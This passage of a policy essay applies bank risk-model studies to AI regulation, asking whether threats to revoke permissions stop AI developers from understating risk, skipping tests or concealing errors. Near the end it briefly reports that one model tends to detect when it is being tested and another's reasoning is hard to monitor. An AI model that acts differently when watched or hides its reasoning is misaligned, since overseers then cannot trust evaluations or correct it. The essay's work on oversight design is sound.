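A bank can be cautious on average and still understate its risk when capital is short. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied had 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, when an accurate model would have had about 0.63. From 2007 to 2009 they had 1.52. A bank with capital to spare loses little by being cautious, and caution keeps supervisors away. But when raising capital is difficult, saving capital now matters more than a penalty that may come next year.

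The two groups of studies also made different comparisons. Pérignon and colleagues compared the accuracy of banks' models with the accuracy claimed for them, while the studies of under-reporting mostly compared banks that had more to gain from it with banks that had less. Some of the early caution was accidental. A bank that adds up its desks' risks without allowing for offsets between them will overstate the total, even if its staff would prefer a lower figure.

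Checks and penalties may also explain part of the difference. Trading models are compared daily with actual results and are subject to a set scale of penalties. Loans take years to go bad, and Plosser and Santos note that US rules specified no penalty for a poor credit model. Banks would plausibly be more careful when errors would soon be discovered, but the studies cover different banks and periods, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

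A firm's caution in calm years is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave under pressure. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a capital shortage might be a competitor's launch or a funding round that depends on the next model.

### Did the threat of revocation matter?

None of these studies separates the fear of revocation from the fear of higher capital charges. Banks under-reported risk even though supervisors could disallow their models throughout the periods studied, so the threat of revocation wasn't enough to prevent under-reporting. It may still have reduced under-reporting, but nobody has observed the same banks without the threat.

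Under the old backtesting rules, the effect of the threat of revocation is best tested above ten exceptions. The multiplier is already at its maximum there, so another exception doesn't increase it, but the supervisor may disallow the model. If banks became more careful at that point, the threat of revocation would be the likely reason. Begley and colleagues chose not to test this boundary because they had only 29 observations in the red zone and because the incentives there conflict. The capped penalty encourages optimism, while the fear of losing the model discourages it.

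In the German study, the loans with more accurate estimates were often in portfolios still waiting for approval, which supervisors delayed until they trusted the model. Banks may have been more careful with these estimates because they still had to persuade the supervisor. Behn and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to capital savings, which is the simpler explanation and fits the larger gaps at banks with more to gain. But if approval played a part, having to apply for permission may discipline a firm more than the risk of losing it, which would favour permissions that expire every year.

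The newer rules for trading desks could provide a cleaner test. A desk loses its permission as soon as it exceeds the limit on exceptions, so researchers could check whether desks close to the limit become more cautious. This test would have to wait until more banks use the models.

### Looking less hard and reporting less

A threat can also change what a firm chooses to find out. In *Regulating a model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) analyse a bank that can produce several risk models and decide which ones to reveal. The regulator can uncover the others by monitoring the bank, and so see a larger share of the evidence, but the bank responds by producing less of it.

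Leitner and Yilmaz find that heavy monitoring is worthwhile if the bank gains either a great deal or very little from having more information. This is probably because a bank with a lot to gain will do the research anyway, while one with little to gain wouldn't have done much even without monitoring. Heavy monitoring does the most damage when the gain is moderate. Leitner and Yilmaz also find that banks produce more information when public models are more precise, though the regulator may then monitor more as well.

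A developer has a commercial reason to learn how well its model writes code, but it gains much less from learning whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If any alarming result could lead the regulator to revoke a permission, the developer might skip exploratory tests and run only the required ones. A regulator could respond by requiring a minimum set of tests and publishing good ones of its own. The incentive to skip tests is also a reason not to treat a bad result as a failure in itself.

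The developer also has to decide what to report. Suppose it discovers that a past finding was wrong. If it reports this, there is a 60% chance that it loses a domain worth 30, an expected loss of 18. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and then a 60% chance that the regulator withdraws the whole permission, worth 100, for concealment. The expected loss from hiding the error is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100, or 12, so the developer expects to lose less by keeping quiet.

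A credible threat to withdraw reliance in one domain can thus make concealment more attractive. To prevent this, the regulator could impose a smaller but certain penalty for a fault that the developer reports itself, such as a suspension that reduces its payoff by 10. The developer would then expect to lose less by reporting the fault than by hiding it. The penalty also has to exceed what the developer gained from the mistake. If the optimistic finding was worth 7 and the suspension reduced the payoff by only 5, the developer could report the mistake later and still gain 2.

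This follows a theory of law enforcement by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in which offenders report themselves because they prefer a sure penalty to the risk of a much heavier one. Drawing on banking, Begley and colleagues add that the theory leaves out the possibility that money is worth more to a firm today than when the penalty arrives. A bank in a crisis may therefore risk the heavier penalty, and so may a developer a week before a major launch.

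### Would the regulator carry out the threat?

The developer's behaviour depends on what it expects the regulator to do, and regulators have reasons to protect important firms. In Colliard's theory, a national supervisor may want different capital requirements from those an international authority sets. It then tolerates biased models because they let it apply the requirements it prefers without openly changing the rules.

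There is some evidence that national authorities are lenient with their own banks, although it concerns capital accounting and not risk models. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied how banks responded to a 2011 capital exercise by the EU's banking authority. Banks increased their regulatory capital by changing the adjustments they made when calculating it, without a matching rise in shareholders' equity or a fall in risk. How much they did this varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient.

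An AI regulator could face stronger pressure not to revoke reliance. There are few frontier developers, and a government may not want to restrict one whose models it uses or that it sees as a national asset in competition with other countries. A developer can also make revocation less likely by becoming indispensable to hospitals and banks. But a home government will sometimes act against a prominent firm, as when California sued OpenAI, which is based there.

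An automatic first response from the regulator, at least for failures that are easy to establish, would leave less room for such pressure. If the developer would lose only 20 from a suspension, but suspension follows 95% of the time, its expected loss once someone detects the optimism is 19. That is slightly more than the expected loss from the uncertain withdrawal of a domain worth 30. A developer will still doubt the threat if it expects politicians to change the rule once a large company is affected.

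### What developers have done so far

AI developers sometimes assume the worse answer when they are unsure. Anthropic did this when it added biological safeguards for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI did when it restricted internal work on Astra. Both companies have also published unflattering results, including that Opus 5.5 tends to detect tests and that Astra's reasoning is difficult to monitor.

These decisions count against the idea that developers always choose the most convenient finding. But neither company held a permission that it could lose, so their decisions aren't evidence of how developers respond to the threat of revocation. The companies may have acted out of concern about the risks, to protect their reputations or to avoid lawsuits. A developer can also use a high rating to advertise how capable its model is. Like the Canadian banks' caution, a cautious rating may do a developer little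 harm if it can add safeguards and release the model anyway.

Disclosure is also hard to interpret because outsiders mostly see what developers choose to disclose. Even if California is right that OpenAI told investigators about many more incidents than it had made public, that doesn't show that fear of a penalty caused the difference.

A regulator could use the methods of the banking studies to test for optimistic assessments as it introduces permissions. It could ask several developers to assess the same openly available model, as banks do when they share a loan, and see whether those with more to gain report lower risk. It could also introduce permissions in a random order, so that one developer's cyberattack findings affected its obligations a year before another's did. Outside evaluators would test both developers' models throughout. If a developer's findings became more optimistic than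 the outside results once they affected its obligations, the regulator would know that the incentive to understate risk was stronger than the threat of revocation.

To measure the effect of revocation itself, the regulator would also have to vary the terms of revocation, for example by excluding some developers for three months after a failure and others for a year, while keeping all other rules the same. There are so few frontier developers that even a well-designed trial would take years to give a clear answer.
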